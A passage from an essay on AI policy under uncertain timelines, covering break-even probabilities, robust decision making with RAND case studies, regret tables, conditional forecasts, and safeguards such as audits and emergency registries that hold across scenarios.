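The "continuous" category is the least convincing. Unlike training safety inspectors, funding AI research may bring dangerous systems closer if it speeds up the research, while safeguards take as long to build as before. On Kokotajlo's early 2026 figures, the chance that the three-year inspectorate comes too late would rise from 28% to roughly 40% if every date moved a year earlier. The benefits of faster research might outweigh this, particularly if a rival would otherwise take the lead, but the case for the policy still depends on timelines.

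Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that if the most aggressive forecasts are right, much of what they recommend may come too late. They take this as a reason to hurry, which makes sense for measures that can be finished quickly, but for slower ones it is mainly a reason to have a simpler substitute ready.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Even a forecast that stretches from next year to the next century can help a government decide whether to start a cheap safeguard now. If the probability were spread evenly over a hundred years, a four-year window would hold 4% of it, so a safeguard that averts a loss more than 25 times its cost would be worth starting now. This rule is less helpful when the possible loss is enormous, such as human extinction, because almost every safeguard passes. The government then has to rank safeguards by how much expected loss each would avert for the same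 money.

A more damaging criticism is that the probabilities come from untested models. Sarma and colleagues point out that one person or a small team usually builds each influential model, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. If a government multiplies a 35% probability from such a model by an estimated loss, the result can look like a measurement even though it rests on a guess.

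Officials can partly avoid this by using a break-even probability, as they would for a trigger. For the inspectorate, that probability is k/D, or 10%. Kokotajlo's and Ord's figures could both be somewhat wrong without changing the answer.

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, extends this idea to many uncertainties at once. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which experts agree on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. That works when forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial. When they are not, people either argue about the forecast and do nothing, or trust it and choose a plan that fails. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail:

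1. Officials and other participants define their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, to see how each plan performs.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions that make a plan fail.
4. Officials compare possible improvements, choose some, and test the new plan in the same way.

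A water agency in southern California used the method to check a 25-year plan that had ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than expected. Costs were that high only in futures where rainfall fell by a tenth or more, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. When the plan kept the same early investments but added a check of supply and demand every five years, with corrections if the gap grew too wide, the number of expensive futures fell to about 30. The agency also expanded its water recycling and its storage for dry years, which brought the number down to 25. Even people who doubted climate change supported the plan, because they did not have to agree on how likely it was.

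The method can also reveal that a conclusion depends on one assumption. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions, including this one, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the guarantee. Before basing a policy on an AI forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown, a government should test that assumption in the same way.

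### A small example with AI

Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is the gap between how well a plan does in a given future and how well the best available plan would have done. In the inspectorate example, with D at 1,000 and k at 100, the government could also set up a partial version within a few months, which would cost 50 and avert 400 of the loss. Postponing the full version would mean starting it four years later. The table gives the regret of each plan.

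| Plan | AI arrives before 2029 | AI arrives 2029–2032 | AI arrives later | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 350 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Start the full version now | 450 | 0 | 100 | 450 |
| Quick version now, full version later | 0 | 550 | 50 | 550 |
| Start both now | 100 | 50 | 150 | 150 |

Starting both is close to the best plan in every column, though it is never the best. This comparison requires no probabilities. Starting both also comes out ahead under Kokotajlo's probabilities, while starting only the full version comes out very slightly ahead under Ord's.

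The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask in *Tough enough?* whether robust decision making avoids relying on probabilities. The method recommends plans that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures, but analysts have to decide how to measure that range. If they simulate 1,000 futures and AI arrives before 2035 in 800 of them, a plan designed for early arrival will look robust. Counting futures this way treats them all as equally likely, which is a probability judgement that nobody has defended. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may have an answer.

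A government could choose a plan that is good enough in most futures instead of looking for the best one overall. One suggested defence of this approach draws on approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. The candidate acceptable to most voters may be nobody's favourite, and a plan could similarly be worth choosing because it is acceptable in most futures, even if it is not the best plan for any of them.

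Worst-case regret doesn't require counting futures, but the result depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. If they add one in which the inspectorate comes under a single powerful company's control and does great harm, starting early may no longer look safe. The method is therefore more useful for finding a plan's weaknesses than for proving it has none.

### Asking what a policy would change

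Even with a perfect forecast, officials may not know what to do. Sarma and colleagues note that a 20% chance of disaster does not by itself show whether a particular policy would make the disaster less likely. The decision rule has the same limitation, because using D requires already knowing how much loss the safeguard would avert.

A government can use conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if it adopts a policy and what will happen if it does not. *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey*, an interview from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of forecasting what charging infrastructure for electric cars will look like in a given year if a certain policy is in force. For AI, forecasters could estimate the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2030 with and without compulsory audits.

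Comparing forecasts of the risk with and without a policy doesn't necessarily show the policy's effect. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is entering a dangerous period. In a dangerous period, the government passes an audit law 80% of the time, and the risk of an attack is 30% with the law and 40% without it. In a calm period, it passes the law 20% of the time, and the risk is 5% with it and 10% without. The law reduces the risk in both cases. But a correct forecaster would give a 25% chance of an attack if the law passes and 16% if it doesn't. The first figure is higher because governments mostly pass such laws when they have reason to worry, not because audits cause attacks.

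Question writers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to suppose that a lottery decided whether the law passed. Checking the answers is harder, since nobody sees what would have happened if the government had made the other choice. In a test described by Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so governments should probably use conditional questions to find disagreements about a policy's effects before relying on the numbers.

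*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside agency build forecasting systems with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each system would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1 to 12 months if a company deployed a model or continued its research, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. This could give earlier warning than waiting for a model to show a dangerous ability in tests. But the agency would build the forecasters on leading AI models, so they may share the faults of the models they judge. Disasters are also too rare to show whether a forecast of 2% should have been 0.2%.

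### Measures that survive a wrong forecast

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has tried to find policies that work however AI develops. Its *AI Preparedness* assesses more than forty options against five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI automates its own development, and keeps twenty. Those it rates most urgent include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and funding basic safety research.

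This is a simpler exercise than robust decision making, because evaluators scored the options by judgement instead of running a model. CFG warns that the twenty measures depend on one another, and that carrying out only some of them may not produce even partial results. That is a considerable weakness in a plan meant to be robust, since governments rarely carry out a whole plan. A jointly governed European AI laboratory, for example, would need the new computing zones on the same list, although hiring experts would help even if every other proposal failed.

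The case for a policy is stronger when people who expect different futures agree on it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists what Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the *AI 2027* writers all support. It calls for AI companies to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and for stronger whistleblower protection. It says governments should build their own expertise and watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and that current AI systems should not control critical infrastructure on their own. It also says the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn how to use it.

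The authors also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts much earlier, but none of the shared policies depended on the old date. But the list was a compromise between two groups, so it leaves out powers they would disagree about, such as the power to stop a company's research.

Plans for responding to accidents also remain useful when the date is uncertain. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and say little about how companies and governments would work together if prevention fails. In experiments on climate cooperation, people who wanted to cooperate still contributed too little to avert a catastrophe when they did not know where the threshold was. Mengesha expects the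 same problem with AI, because each company is unsure where the danger begins and what the others will do. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies state in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. Some might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for the same kind of preparation. If AI accidents become common, a country's gains from AI will depend on both how early it gets the technology and how much damage it avoids, so a country that comes second but copes better with accidents could end up ahead. The argument covers futures between abundance and catastrophe. Backup systems would be much less useful against a superintelligence that people could not control.

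The table compares some measures under each framing.

| Measure | Decisive-point framing | Probabilistic framing | Gradualist framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI | They can judge claims that an explosion has begun | They can update the forecasts | They can check systems that hospitals and banks use |
| Audits and whistleblower protection | Officials learn sooner about secret research | Forecasters get better data | Companies find it harder to hide ordinary failures |
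| Stronger defences for hospitals and power grids | A sudden new attack does less damage | Useful at any date | They also stop today's hackers |
| A crash programme to build AGI first | May secure the lead, or start a race | Depends on the odds that the winner takes everything | Takes chips and money away from adoption |
| An agreement to delay superintelligence | Buys time to prepare | Depends on the odds of disaster and the benefits lost | No clear system to delay |
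| Waiting for job losses before building a benefits system | Too late | Pays off only if change is slow | Reasonable if change takes decades, though the system takes years to build |

The measures in the first three rows are worth adopting under any of the framings, and a government can adopt them without settling the date. But they are fairly mild. An inspector who discovers that a company is losing control of its automated research can do little unless the law lets somebody stop the research. That power could do serious harm if a government misused it or used it too early, so it has a large k. A legislature deciding whether to grant it therefore still has to judge how likely the danger is.
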